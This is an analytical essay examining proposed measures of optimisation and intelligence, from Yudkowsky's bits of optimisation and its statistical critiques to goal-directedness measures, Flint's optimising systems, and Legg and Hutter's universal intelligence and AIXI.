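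Even so, a description without goals may be better. If a coin always lands heads, we gain nothing by saying that it wants to, since "it always lands heads" is just as short and makes the same predictions. Yudkowsky thinks that goals are useful when we can predict where a process will end but not how it will get there. In a game against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, we could be confident of losing without being able to predict its moves. With billiard balls, we normally have to follow every collision to know where they will stop. He adds that this depends on the observer, since a powerful enough mind could predict a human brain as we predict a machine, without needing to mention what the person wants.

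In a comment on *Optimization*, Robin Hanson said that we can explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something unless we restrict the possible preferences, but that this did not seem to cause much trouble in practice. Yudkowsky explains that most things we describe as optimisers have preferences that outlast our observations of them, and that similar things, such as two humans, often have similar preferences. We can therefore test a guess about preferences on new behaviour. We can sometimes recognise optimisation without knowing the final goal. If we found alien cables that were superb at carrying electricity, we could infer that something had optimised them, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for.

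### Bits of optimisation are not bits of evidence

Statisticians already use Yudkowsky's formula under another name. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the tested hypothesis is true. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend converting it into an "S-value", which is minus its base-two logarithm. A result with an S-value of *s* bits is as surprising as *s* heads in a row from a fair coin. The traditional significance threshold, a p-value of 0.05, is about 4.3 bits. If the hypothesis is that no optimiser is present, and "more extreme" means "higher in the preference ordering", the S-value is the optimisation power.

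Rafi and Greenland stress that these bits are evidence against the hypothesis together with all its background assumptions, not evidence for any particular alternative. Twenty heads in a row give 20 bits of evidence against a fair, untouched coin, but the coin may have two heads. Similarly, a high optimisation score may only mean that someone chose the wrong baseline.

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* also argued that judging whether an optimiser is present requires a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the actual outcome if there is an optimiser, divided by its probability if there is not. Yudkowsky's formula instead uses a tail probability, which also counts all the better outcomes that did not happen. If we knew that any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against an optimiser, even though the probability of getting an outcome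 at least that good by chance is only 1/1,024.

Suppose there are eight outcomes, all equally likely without an optimiser, and that an optimiser would get the best one 90 per cent of the time and the second best 8 per cent of the time. The second best outcome scores 2 bits, because two of the eight outcomes are at least as good. But observing it makes an optimiser slightly less likely, since its probability is 0.08 with an optimiser and 0.125 without, a ratio of 0.64.

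The commenter also pointed out that Yudkowsky's reasoning works when an optimiser is equally likely to have any level of power. Suppose its score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 bits. The probability that it scores between 10 and 11 bits is then 1/100, while the probability of getting such a score by chance is 1/1,024 − 1/2,048 = 1/2,048. A score in that range therefore favours an optimiser over chance by about 20 to 1. For a score between 20 and 21 bits the ratio is about 21,000 to 1, and each further bit doubles it. A score below 1 bit favours chance by 50 to 1.

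Statisticians have worked out limits on how much evidence a p-value can provide when we know less about the alternative. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, use the bound 1/(−*e p* ln *p*), which holds under assumptions they consider reasonable. A p-value of 0.05 then supports the alternative by at most 2.5 to 1. Applying their bound to a one-in-a-million outcome gives about 27,000 to 1, so 19.9 bits of optimisation would provide at most 14.7 bits of evidence.

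The bound depends on the kind of alternative considered. *Empirical Bayes factors for common hypothesis tests* describes another bound, by Held and Ott, which allows evidence of up to about 368,000 to 1, or 18.5 bits, for the same outcome. Their model suits a simple optimiser that generates many random options and keeps the best. The evidence would reach the full million to one only if the optimiser was certain to reach the single best of a million equally likely outcomes. Yudkowsky's claim that highly optimised results are strong evidence of optimisation therefore holds for most plausible optimisers, but the number of bits usually overstates the evidence.

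### Identical digits and a pleasant song

The best-known objection is that bits don't measure how difficult a task is. The commenter who gave the example of ten million identical digits, whom Yudkowsky addressed as Toby, compared it with producing ten million digits that form a pleasant 78-second song when played as an MP3 file at a common quality setting. Far more strings meet this condition, so the song scores less than the 9,999,999 bits for identical digits, even though writing a good song seems to require much more intelligence. If there were 2^1,000,000 pleasant songs, for example, the song would score 9,000,000 bits.

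Yudkowsky replied that writing identical digits looks easy only because we think of a short program for it without noticeable effort. A mind that missed the pattern might struggle with every digit yet find it very easy to sing MP3s. If both minds had to guess at random and a sealed box told them only "right" or "wrong", the identical digits would be the harder task. In his view, people who call the song more impressive are using a more complicated notion, which should be built from optimisation power rather than replace it.

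He had already drawn this distinction in the essay. People give little credit for solutions they find obvious, even if a chimpanzee could never find them, because they start counting from the human level rather than from random noise. They also give credit only once for a method that solves many problems. Deep Blue has to find good moves again in every game, but its programmers did their work once, and an observer will not be more impressed by its thousandth win than by the program that produced it.

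The sealed box is a weak defence, since random guessing would take far too long to solve either task. A commenter also pointed out that the order reverses if the box grades each try, for example by reporting how many neighbouring pairs of digits differ. We can then go through the 9,999,999 pairs one by one, flip all the digits up to that point, and keep the change if the count falls. Each flip affects only one pair, so about ten million tries are enough. No equally simple procedure is likely to turn noise into a good song, even if the box grades every try for pleasantness.

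Another commenter made a similar point with landscapes. Finding the top of a single hill can score the same as finding the highest peak in a mountain range of equal area, even though walking uphill is enough to find the first but often leads to a lesser peak in the range. Yudkowsky answered that he was only adding up a measure, not describing how a space looks to a particular search method. He went further in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, denying that any space is easy or hard to search in absolute terms, except by random selection. On a smooth slope, for example, natural selection would move down in small steps, while a person could use calculus to go straight to the bottom.

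These replies are consistent, but if difficulty depends on the searcher, a score of 9,999,999 bits mainly describes how small the target was. The name "optimisation power" is then misleading, because most people would think it describes the system that hit the target.

To account for difficulty, Yudkowsky suggests measuring how hard it is to find a program that solves the problem. Suppose the shortest program for the identical digits is 100 bits long and the shortest for a pleasant song is 5,000. Random typing would produce those programs with probabilities of 2^−100 and 2^−5,000, so the song would correctly count as harder. But this measure is much closer to Kolmogorov complexity than to the original score.

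### Subtraction and satisfiability

Going up a level does not answer an objection that a commenter made to *How to measure optimisation power*. In a subtraction problem, we know *x* and *z* and need the number *y* for which *x* + *y* = *z*. If *y* has 300 binary digits, one string in 2^300 is correct, so the answer scores 300 bits. In a Boolean satisfiability problem, we need a combination of values that makes a logical formula true. If the formula has 300 true-or-false variables and exactly one combination works, finding it also scores 300 bits. Any calculator can subtract, but nobody has found a method that solves every large satisfiability problem quickly, and many planning, scheduling and design problems can be written in this form. The commenter concluded that a measure which rates a calculator program as highly as a perfect solver for such problems is not very useful.

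Yudkowsky could reply that he defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as the score on a single problem, and that comparing the two programs across domains does distinguish them. Engineers build subtraction out of logical operations, so one can write any subtraction problem as a formula for the solver. The solver would therefore score 300 bits on both problems. The calculator would score 300 on subtraction but 0 on the formula, because it would fail to solve it and every outcome is at least as good as a failure.

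That comparison shows which program can do more, but not why satisfiability is harder. The length of the shortest program doesn't explain this either, because a very short program can solve any formula by trying every combination of variable values. With 300 variables there are about 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the program would eventually succeed, but nobody could wait for it. Commenters argued over whether the measure gives such a program full marks. It does if we score the algorithm with unlimited time, but a particular computer running it with a one-year limit would almost certainly find nothing and score zero.

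## Can bits of optimisation be turned into a sound measure of intelligence?

In October 2008, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, which means achieving unlikely results in many different areas with few resources. He distinguished it from optimisation power because trying every possibility can find an answer without intelligence, given enough time. He suggested measuring intelligence by dividing a system's bits of optimisation by the resources it used, or by asking how much optimisation went into making the system.

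Dividing by resources lowers the scores of exhaustive search and natural selection. Yudkowsky thinks that human engineers with as much time as natural selection has had, and 10^44 experiments, would make far better products than biology has. Division also counts hardware against a system. A senior AI researcher once suggested measuring an AI's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded Yudkowsky of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that programmers should count lines of code as lines spent, not lines produced.

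Some people dispute that efficiency belongs in the definition of intelligence. One commenter imagined a supercomputer that thinks like an eight-year-old and a phone that thinks like a seven-year-old using a thousandth of the resources. Most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent, but dividing optimisation power by resources used would give the phone a much higher score.

### Forty bits and eighty bits

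Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense even for someone who cares about efficiency. Yudkowsky largely agreed, and gave an example in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Suppose two minds pursue the same goal in the same domain, and one achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion operations while the other achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but Yudkowsky thought that the 80-bit mind was probably much better designed.

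We can see how much better by comparing both minds with random guessing. A 40-bit result takes about 2^40, or 1.1 trillion, guesses on average. If each guess takes one operation, the 40-bit mind may only be guessing. An 80-bit result takes about 1.2 × 10^24 guesses, so the 80-bit mind needed 600 billion times fewer operations than a guesser would.

Dividing bits of optimisation by the resources used does not give a sound measure of intelligence, because each extra bit doubles the number of tries a guesser needs. A guesser typically reaches 10 bits after about 1,000 tries, or one bit per 100 tries, and 20 bits after about a million, or one bit per 50,000. The same guesser would therefore appear 500 times less intelligent just because it worked for longer.

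Hanson wanted a production function instead, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on its inputs. We could then ask how much the output changes when one input changes. For exhaustive search, the function is simple, since each doubling of the time adds one bit. A program that tests a billion combinations per second can try every combination for a 30-variable formula in about a second. In a year it can do the same for 54 variables, and a second year would add only one more. The production function describes exhaustive search much better than a single ratio does.

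Hanson admitted that it is hard to group very different tasks and inputs into a few categories, and to decide which inputs count as the system's intelligence. Yudkowsky added that economists rely on interchangeable units. Processor cycles are interchangeable, but ideas mostly aren't, and a second copy of a file adds little value. Economists get round this by using market prices, but somebody in the market still has to work out what things are worth. Prices also can't be used to measure the intelligence of a whole economy, because they might be different in a more intelligent one. And data on what employers pay for a higher IQ cover only differences between humans, not larger ones such as the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

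The AI researcher Steve Omohundro suggested that an AI could have an internal currency. If it allocates its computing power well, moving a little from one task to another should make no difference to its expected utility. But an outside observer who sees an AI give up two units of processor time for one unit of memory can't tell whether memory is really worth twice as much or the AI is bad at using its processor.

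Yudkowsky eventually called the division "handwaving" and accepted that comparing minds with the same resources might give only a partial ordering. In his example, the 80-bit mind did better but also used more resources, so we can't rank the two minds until we know what the 40-bit mind would do with two trillion operations. If it really is guessing, it would reach about 41 bits and clearly be worse. In other cases, one mind may do better with few resources and the other with many, and then neither is more intelligent overall.

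### Comparing with blind search

In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) measure intelligence by comparing the resources used to reach a goal instead of the results. They divide the average amount a blind random search would need by the amount the agent uses. Their measure, *K*, is the base-ten logarithm of that ratio. An agent that reaches its goal in 100 steps when a random search needs an average of 100,000 has a *K* of 3.

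This works well on Yudkowsky's example. If each guess again takes one operation, the 40-bit mind has a *K* of 0.04 and the 80-bit mind has 11.8. Exhaustive search has a *K* of only 0.3, however large the problem, because a program that tries each option once needs about half as many tries as one that guesses at random and sometimes repeats itself.

Chis-Ciure and Levin applied the measure to models of an amoeba following a chemical signal and a flatworm growing a new head after exposure to barium. They found that the modelled organisms were between about 200 and 10^21 times as efficient as blind search, or 2.3 to 21 on their scale. They present these as cautious estimates. If a task has several independent stages, its total *K* is the sum of the stages' scores.

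They acknowledge that *K* is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search. For example, if each move takes more resources for the blind search than for the amoeba, the amoeba will look cleverer than it is. If the blind search can make moves that the amoeba cannot, the amoeba will look less clever than it is. They therefore require the agent and the blind search to have the same possible moves and to use the same resources for each move.

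However, *K* does not solve the problem of subtraction and satisfiability. A random guesser would need about 10^90 tries to find either the 300-digit binary answer to a subtraction or the only solution to a formula with 300 variables. A calculator that does the subtraction in 300 steps has a *K* of about 88. A program that could solve any such formula in a million steps would be extraordinary, but its *K* would be about 84. The calculator scores higher because blind search needs the same number of tries for both problems and the calculator takes fewer steps than the program.

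Other researchers count only one resource, or measure progress relative to the resource used. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test in which people and AI systems explore unfamiliar environments, counts only the actions needed. Its designers call this an "opinionated decision" because it leaves out how much computing an AI does between actions. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce physical resource into progress towards its goal.

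Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, subtract the effort of making a decision from the utility gained, instead of dividing by it. They measure this effort in bits of information, and it grows as the decision-maker departs from its default behaviour. Choosing one of four options for certain, when the default is to pick at random, takes 2 bits. If each bit subtracts one unit of utility, the choice is worthwhile only if it gains more than two units. This is a sensible way to make decisions, but someone has to choose how much utility to subtract per bit.

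### No formula for "cross-domain"

Yudkowsky did not provide a formula for the "cross-domain" part of his definition. Adding up a system's bits over many tasks would give it a higher score for repeating the same task. Bits for independent tasks add, so Deep Blue would get a hundred times as many bits for winning a hundred games as for winning one, although playing more chess does not make it more intelligent.

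We could count each domain only once, but then we would have to decide what a domain is. If chess, draughts and Go are separate domains, a program that plays only these three games looks three times as versatile as it would if they were a single domain.

Averaging over every possible problem doesn't work either. The commenter who raised the pleasant song example mentioned the "no free lunch" theorems, under which all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem has equal weight. A method that does well on smooth landscapes must do badly on misleading ones, which are just as numerous. A useful average must therefore give some problems more weight, as Legg and Hutter do with simpler environments.

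### What would have happened otherwise?

Even for a single task, the number of bits depends on what would have happened without the agent. The discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its builder thinks there is only a 1 in 2,048 chance that the room would be tidy without it, so the robot scores 11 bits. In a house where somebody tidies up every other day, the same robot might score 1 bit for the same work. If the room would certainly have stayed untidy, the score would be infinite.

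A critic objected that this makes optimisation depend on our knowledge. If we know exactly how the robot works, its success doesn't surprise us, so it seems the robot should no longer count as an optimiser. The reply was that the score compares what happened with what would have happened without the robot, and knowing more about the robot doesn't change what would have happened without it. To avoid relying on an imagined world, we can set up two identical messy rooms and put the robot in only one.

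That answers the complaint for rooms, but to check that a room tidies itself only once in 2,048 times, we would need to watch thousands of rooms without robots. For a company or a government, there is usually no second copy to watch.

We could avoid this by giving every conceivable outcome the same weight, but another commenter explained why that is a bad idea. If the list of outcomes includes a vast number of ways the laws of physics could break, and we rank "the laws of physics continue" first, then anything counts as a superb optimiser. With 2^50 outcomes on the list, a brick would score 50 bits.

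A more basic problem is that we have to remove the agent from our picture of the world without removing anything else. Yudkowsky described being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city, where he could predict that they would arrive but not which turns the friend would take. If there are ten junctions with three exits each and only one route leads to the airport, a driver who turned at random would get there once in 59,049 trips on average, so the friend scores 15.8 bits.

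But turning at random is only one way of removing the friend. If there were no driver, the car wouldn't move and the score would be infinite. If a taxi driver took over, the car would almost certainly get to the airport and the friend would score about zero. To choose between these, we have to know which part of the scene is the agent and which abilities to take away from it. We can therefore use the measure to test a suspected optimiser, but not to find one. This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who wanted a definition that would let us recognise intelligence by observation instead of assuming it from the start.

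Comparing the world with and without a possible optimiser can also give credit to the wrong thing. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) discusses an example from the AI researcher Daniel Filan. A person working to make money would make none without a liver, so the comparison makes the liver seem to be optimising for money.

Recent mathematical work mostly takes the baseline as given. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a number called "optimization pressure" controls how far an agent's behaviour may move from a starting distribution, in which it chooses at random from a fixed set of policies. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents optimising power by a number *k*, where zero leaves the starting distribution unchanged and the expected value approaches the best possible as *k* grows without limit. Many different processes satisfy these conditions,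 so a *k* of 5 need not mean the same thing for two of them. These numbers help prove what happens as an agent gets stronger, but they are not meant for comparing two real agents. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, has suggested a more specific baseline made of randomly generated programs.

### Six requirements that lead back to utility

Even with an agreed baseline, optimisation power ignores how much better one outcome is than another. In a follow-up to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that accounts for this. They hoped to do for optimisation what Claude Shannon did for information in 1948, when he turned a vague idea into a quantity with a unit.

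They compared the default probabilities of the outcomes with the probabilities after an agent acts, and listed six requirements for a score:

- Tiny changes in the probabilities or utilities should not make the score jump.
- Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number should make no difference.
- Adding the same number to all the utilities should make no difference.
- The score should be zero if the expected utility does not change.
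- An action that leads to higher expected utility should get a higher score.
- If an agent chooses between two actions at random, its score should be the average of their scores, weighted by how likely it is to choose each one.

They also wanted the measure to be interesting and not weird. In particular, it should not just be expected utility under another name.

Unfortunately, they proved that any measure meeting all six requirements is expected utility on a different scale. The last requirement lets us score each outcome and find an action's score by averaging. The fifth means that these averages must rank all gambles in the same order as expected utility does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if the averages of two sets of outcome scores rank all gambles alike, the sets can differ only in their zero and their unit. The outcome scores are therefore the utilities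 on a different scale. The fourth requirement puts the zero at the default expected utility, which leaves only the unit to choose.

Optimisation power avoids this result because it fails three of the requirements, and a small example shows the consequences. Suppose three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely by default. The outcome worth 4 scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The outcome worth 3 scores 0.58 bits, since two of the three outcomes are at least that good, and the worst outcome scores 0. Averaging these gives the following results.

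| Action | Expected utility | Average optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Get 3 for certain | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| Do nothing | 2.33 | 0.72 bits |
| Flip a coin between 0 and 4 | 2 | 0.79 bits |

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel used the first and last rows to show that an action can have higher expected utility but a lower score. The middle row adds to the problem, because doing nothing scores higher than securing a good result, and the agent that makes its own situation worse scores highest.

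The score can also jump when an outcome's value changes slightly. The best outcome still scores 1.58 bits when the middle outcome is worth 3.99, but if the middle outcome is worth 4, the two tie and both score 0.58 bits.

Yudkowsky could object that he scored outcomes, not gambles. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel added the averaging, as they say themselves. Yudkowsky compares uncertain plans by expected utility, so getting 3 for certain beats the coin flip. This defence seems fair, but his approach requires a list of all possible plans with a weight for each, and plans are even harder to count than outcomes.

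One reader questioned whether a good measure should follow expected utility. Someone who wants only money might earn more from a menial job than from robbing a stranger and getting away with it. Under the fifth requirement, taking the job is the greater feat of optimisation, even though the robbery may be much harder. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimisation. The requirements measure how much an agent gets of what it wants, while the reader had in mind how hard the result was to achieve.

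Alex Altair, who also works on the theory of optimisation, thinks it was a mistake to look for a utility-based measure. He sees optimisation as movement up a ranking, which a ball rolling downhill does without comparing any gambles. Only an agent that has to choose between uncertain results needs to know how much better one outcome is than another. If so, the table shows that average bits are the wrong tool for judging agents, but it doesn't undermine the concept of optimisation. Optimisation in this sense still wouldn't measure intelligence, because intelligent agents choose between uncertain results all the time.

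### Measures that give something up

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried a version of optimisation power that replaces probability with utility. They measure utility from the worst outcome, and ask what share of the default total comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. In the example, the outcome worth 4 provides 4/7 of the total, so the score is 0.81 bits. But adding an outcome worth −1,000 that never happens nearly doubles the score, to 1.58 bits. This is odd, and they rejected the idea because of this kind of sensitivity.

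In 2012, Altair suggested dividing the rate of change of expected utility by the current expected utility. For the agent that gets 3 for certain, expected utility rises from 2.33 to 3, a gain of 29 per cent. Adding 100 to every utility leaves the preferences the same but reduces the gain to 0.65 per cent, because percentages require a true zero and utility doesn't have one.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies agents, proposed giving up the averaging requirement instead. His measure is based on disturbance, which is how far an action moves the probabilities from their default values, for better or worse. An agent's score is the smallest disturbance that would have raised expected utility as much as the agent did. An agent that causes a large disturbance for a small gain therefore gets only a small score.

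MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In the example, the smallest disturbance that raises the expected utility to 3 moves half of the worst outcome's probability to the best one. The probabilities of 0, 3 and 4 change from a third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which is a disturbance of 0.14 bits. The agent that gets 3 for certain disturbed the world more than this, but scores only 0.14. Doing nothing scores 0 and the coin flip scores −0.02, so all three actions are now in the right order. The coin flip's score is negative because when an action makes things worse, its score is minus the smallest disturbance that would undo the loss.

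The measure satisfies the first five requirements, but it no longer assigns bits of optimisation to single outcomes. Suppose that a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default. Raising the chance of the good one to 75 per cent scores 0.21 bits, but making it certain scores infinity, because the bad outcome then has zero probability where the default gave it some. Swapping the two distributions in the formula would make certainty worth 1 bit, the same as Yudkowsky's score. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allow for other ways of measuring disturbance, so anyone using the measure must choose one.

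### Utility as a length of code

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) gets bits from utility in a different way. An efficient code uses shorter strings for common things than for rare ones. In Morse code, the common letter E is a single dot, while Q takes four symbols. Wentworth imagines a code that uses shorter descriptions for the states of the world that an agent likes. If the agent wants a house, a finished house takes fewer bits to describe than a pile of timber, so building the house reduces the number of bits needed to describe the world.

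For any utility function with a finite number of outcomes, an agent can maximise expected utility by minimising the average length of the outcome's description. We give each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility, and use the best code for those probabilities. For outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the weights are 1, 8 and 16, which add up to 25, so the code lengths are log₂ 25, log₂ (25/8) and log₂ (25/16), or 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits.

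The reason is that each length is 4.64 minus the utility, so the bits an agent saves are the utility it gains, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out. If we double the utilities to 0, 6 and 8, moving from the worst outcome to the middle one saves 6 bits instead of 3, although the agent's preferences have not changed. Wentworth, who notes this freedom to rescale utilities himself, was trying to better understand what agents do, not to compare them. His result lets us split an agent's task into making the world more predictable and making it resemble a particular model. This may be useful in theory, but the number of bits is arbitrary.

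A commenter suggested that the behaviour of real agents might determine the scale, because they ignore very small differences in utility. An agent that almost always takes the better option, even when it is only slightly better, would have a larger scale than one that often takes the worse option.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) do something close to this in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They imagine a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and ask how strongly its behaviour suggests that it wants cheese if it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. For every possible success rate, they construct a model of a mouse that succeeds at that rate but otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. They then choose the model that best predicts the original mouse's behaviour and compare its predictions with those of a coin flip.

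Here the best match is an imaginary mouse that also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. It predicts the real mouse 0.28 bits per move better than a coin flip does. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19.) A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling the value of the cheese does not change the score, because the method fits the scale of the values to the mouse's behaviour.

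They also tried the method on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. The score fell as they made the agent act at random more often. When they enlarged the goal from one square up to four along each edge, even the best possible agent's score fell. Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming at it, much as hitting a large target counts as few bits of optimisation power.

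This is probably the most carefully worked-out successor to Yudkowsky's measure, but it does not measure intelligence. A mouse choosing between left and right can score at most 1 bit per move, however clever it is. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, although the paper mentions that one could make this mouse's score negative.

The method also requires someone to decide which part of the world is making decisions and what it might care about. If we let a system care about its own actions, every system that never acts at random gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it writes. They also warn that two nearly identical agents can get very different scores. For example, two agents that differ only in their first move may spend the rest of their time in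 different places.

### Recovering from a disturbance

Flint does without a baseline by looking at whether a system still reaches a result after somebody interferes, rather than at how improbable the result is. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points, which he calls the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of targets, even if something disturbs it on the way.

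One example is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If we replace its current guess with another number partway through, it will still arrive at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give the wrong answer if we changed a number they were using. A team of builders with a blueprint is similar, because they will rebuild a wall if we knock it down. A satellite fails the test because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a push. Billiard balls also fail, because moving one changes where they all stop.

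The test handles well some cases that cause problems for Yudkowsky's measure. Filan complained that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimiser because it keeps water in a bottle. If each molecule would otherwise be as likely to be outside as inside, keeping 100 molecules in would score 100 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, and a real bottle holds far more molecules. The bottle is not an optimising system under Flint's definition, because a molecule that we move outside has no tendency to go back in.

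Flint thinks we should stop asking whether the liver or some other part does the optimising. A person, their liver and the economy together form a system that tends towards a fuller bank account, and asking whether the liver is the optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This view removes the need to draw a boundary around the agent, but any measure of optimisation then applies to the whole system. Measuring the person's intelligence still requires a boundary around the person.

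Flint suggests describing an optimising system by how many kinds of disturbance it can survive and how large, how clearly we can separate the part that optimises from the part it works on, and how easily a tiny change can give it a different target. A ball in a valley will roll to the bottom after a push, but not if a barrier is in its way. A robot programmed to move the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory could make it take the ball to the top instead, but no change that small would redirect the ball without the robot.

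These descriptions are informative, but they do not correspond closely to intelligence. A tree can grow back after someone cuts through its trunk, and Flint says no machine could recover from so much damage. The robot, which most people would call more intelligent, may stop working if a single bit changes in the wrong part of its memory. Flint also says that a program that recognises faces in photographs is an AI system but not an optimising system.

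Flint's definition does not give a number either. In *Defining optimization*, Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, calls defining optimisation one of its core research problems. The group's preferred definition, like Altair's, uses only a ranking of states and the order of events in time. *Order-theoretic optimization* explains that this is enough to tell whether a system is moving up the ranking, but usually not whether it is optimising more strongly than another system. That comparison typically also requires probabilities or utilities.

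An obvious way to get a number from Flint's definition is to compare the size of the target with the size of the basin. Suppose a ball can start anywhere in a valley one metre wide, and friction always stops it within the central centimetre. The target is a hundredth of the basin's width, which gives 6.6 bits. But we could also measure the valley by height. If its sides rise with the square of the distance from the centre, the ball ends up in the lowest ten-thousandth of the valley's height, which gives 13.3 bits. The ball and the valley are the same in both cases, and the definition doesn't specify which measurement to use.

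## Can intelligence be averaged over every possible environment?

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as success across many domains but gave no formula for combining them. Legg and Hutter had already published one in 2007. Their measure, universal intelligence, adds up an agent's expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight.

### The formula term by term

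The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every computable environment μ.

The agent π is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far, so it could be a person, a program or a coin toss. The environment μ answers each action with an observation and a reward. The environment can involve chance, as long as some program can calculate the probabilities. Rewards take the place of goals, so in a chess environment the agent might get a reward for checkmate and nothing for any other move.

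V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment over an endless run. Legg and Hutter allow only environments where this total never exceeds 1. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give the example of a robot with three buttons. In each round a ball appears at random in one of three cells, and the robot earns a reward by pressing the matching button. The reward is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, so a perfect player earns 1 in total. A robot that always presses the first button is right a third of the time and can expect 1/3. A robot that needs ten rounds to work out the rule then has less than a thousandth of the total reward left to earn.

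K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. This weighting keeps the infinite sum finite. Legg and Hutter also appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data.

Suppose there are only two environments, a maze with complexity 3 and a card game with complexity 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, so it scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.116. Agent B earns 0.5 in the maze and 1.0 in the card game, so it scores 0.5/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.094. A is more intelligent by this measure, although B earns more reward in total.

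Ratios between these scores mean little. Some very simple environments give the full reward whatever the agent does, which adds the same amount to every agent's score. If we include one with complexity 2, A scores 0.366 and B scores 0.344, and A's lead shrinks from 23 per cent to 6 per cent.

### AIXI

In 2000 Hutter described an ideal agent called AIXI. It begins by treating every computable environment as possible, with probabilities that follow the same weights, so the maze starts out four times as likely as the card game. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across all the environments that are still possible.

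AIXI has the highest universal intelligence by construction, because it maximises the same average that defines the score. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, point out that AIXI does not earn the most reward in every environment. A specialist can beat it at one task or a fixed set of tasks, but loses to it once the set is broad enough. They add that AIXI is a learning method, so anyone comparing it with a trained language model should first give AIXI the same training data.

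Nobody can run AIXI or calculate the score. Both involve infinitely many environments, and both need Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. To be sure we had found the shortest program for an environment, we would need to know what every shorter program eventually does, and some of those run forever. Some algorithms approach AIXI as they get more computing power, but Genewein and colleagues warn that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence.

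Even so, some programs can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves this with a table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation for a fixed number of initial steps. If rewards after those steps count for little, an agent that looks up its moves in the table scores almost as well as AIXI. An agent that does no reasoning can therefore get nearly the highest score, although filling in the table would be difficult. The thesis also shows that the lowest score is as hard to get as the highest, since an agent must understand its environment to avoid every reward.

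### A different machine, a different winner

The complexity of an environment depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language we use to describe it. On another machine, the card game might have complexity 3 and the maze 5. B would then score higher, even though neither agent has changed.

| Agent | Reward in maze | Reward in card game | Score if the maze is simpler | Score if the card game is simpler |
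|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.094 | 0.141 |

Universal intelligence uses an environment's complexity as an exponent when weighting it, so the choice of universal machine can greatly change the weight. Any universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, so switching machines changes complexity by at most the interpreter's length. Computer scientists often treat this change as harmless, since 100 bits hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a million bits. But the same 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

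Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much control over the scores someone gains by picking the reference machine. Their construction works for any program, such as one that always presses the left button. Each environment is given a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent keeps pressing left, but gives no further reward once the agent presses anything else. The machine is chosen to make the twins so much simpler that they have 99 per cent of the total weight. An agent that deviates can then expect a reward of at most 0.01 from that point on. As long as AIXI expects more than that from pressing left, it will press left too, so the program scores as high as AIXI or very nearly.

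The same trick works for any computable agent, however foolish. Leike and Hutter therefore call this kind of intelligence "entirely subjective". For the same reason, an AIXI designed for one machine can score terribly on another. An AIXI built for the machine that favours pressing left will get about the same score as the left-presser on any machine.

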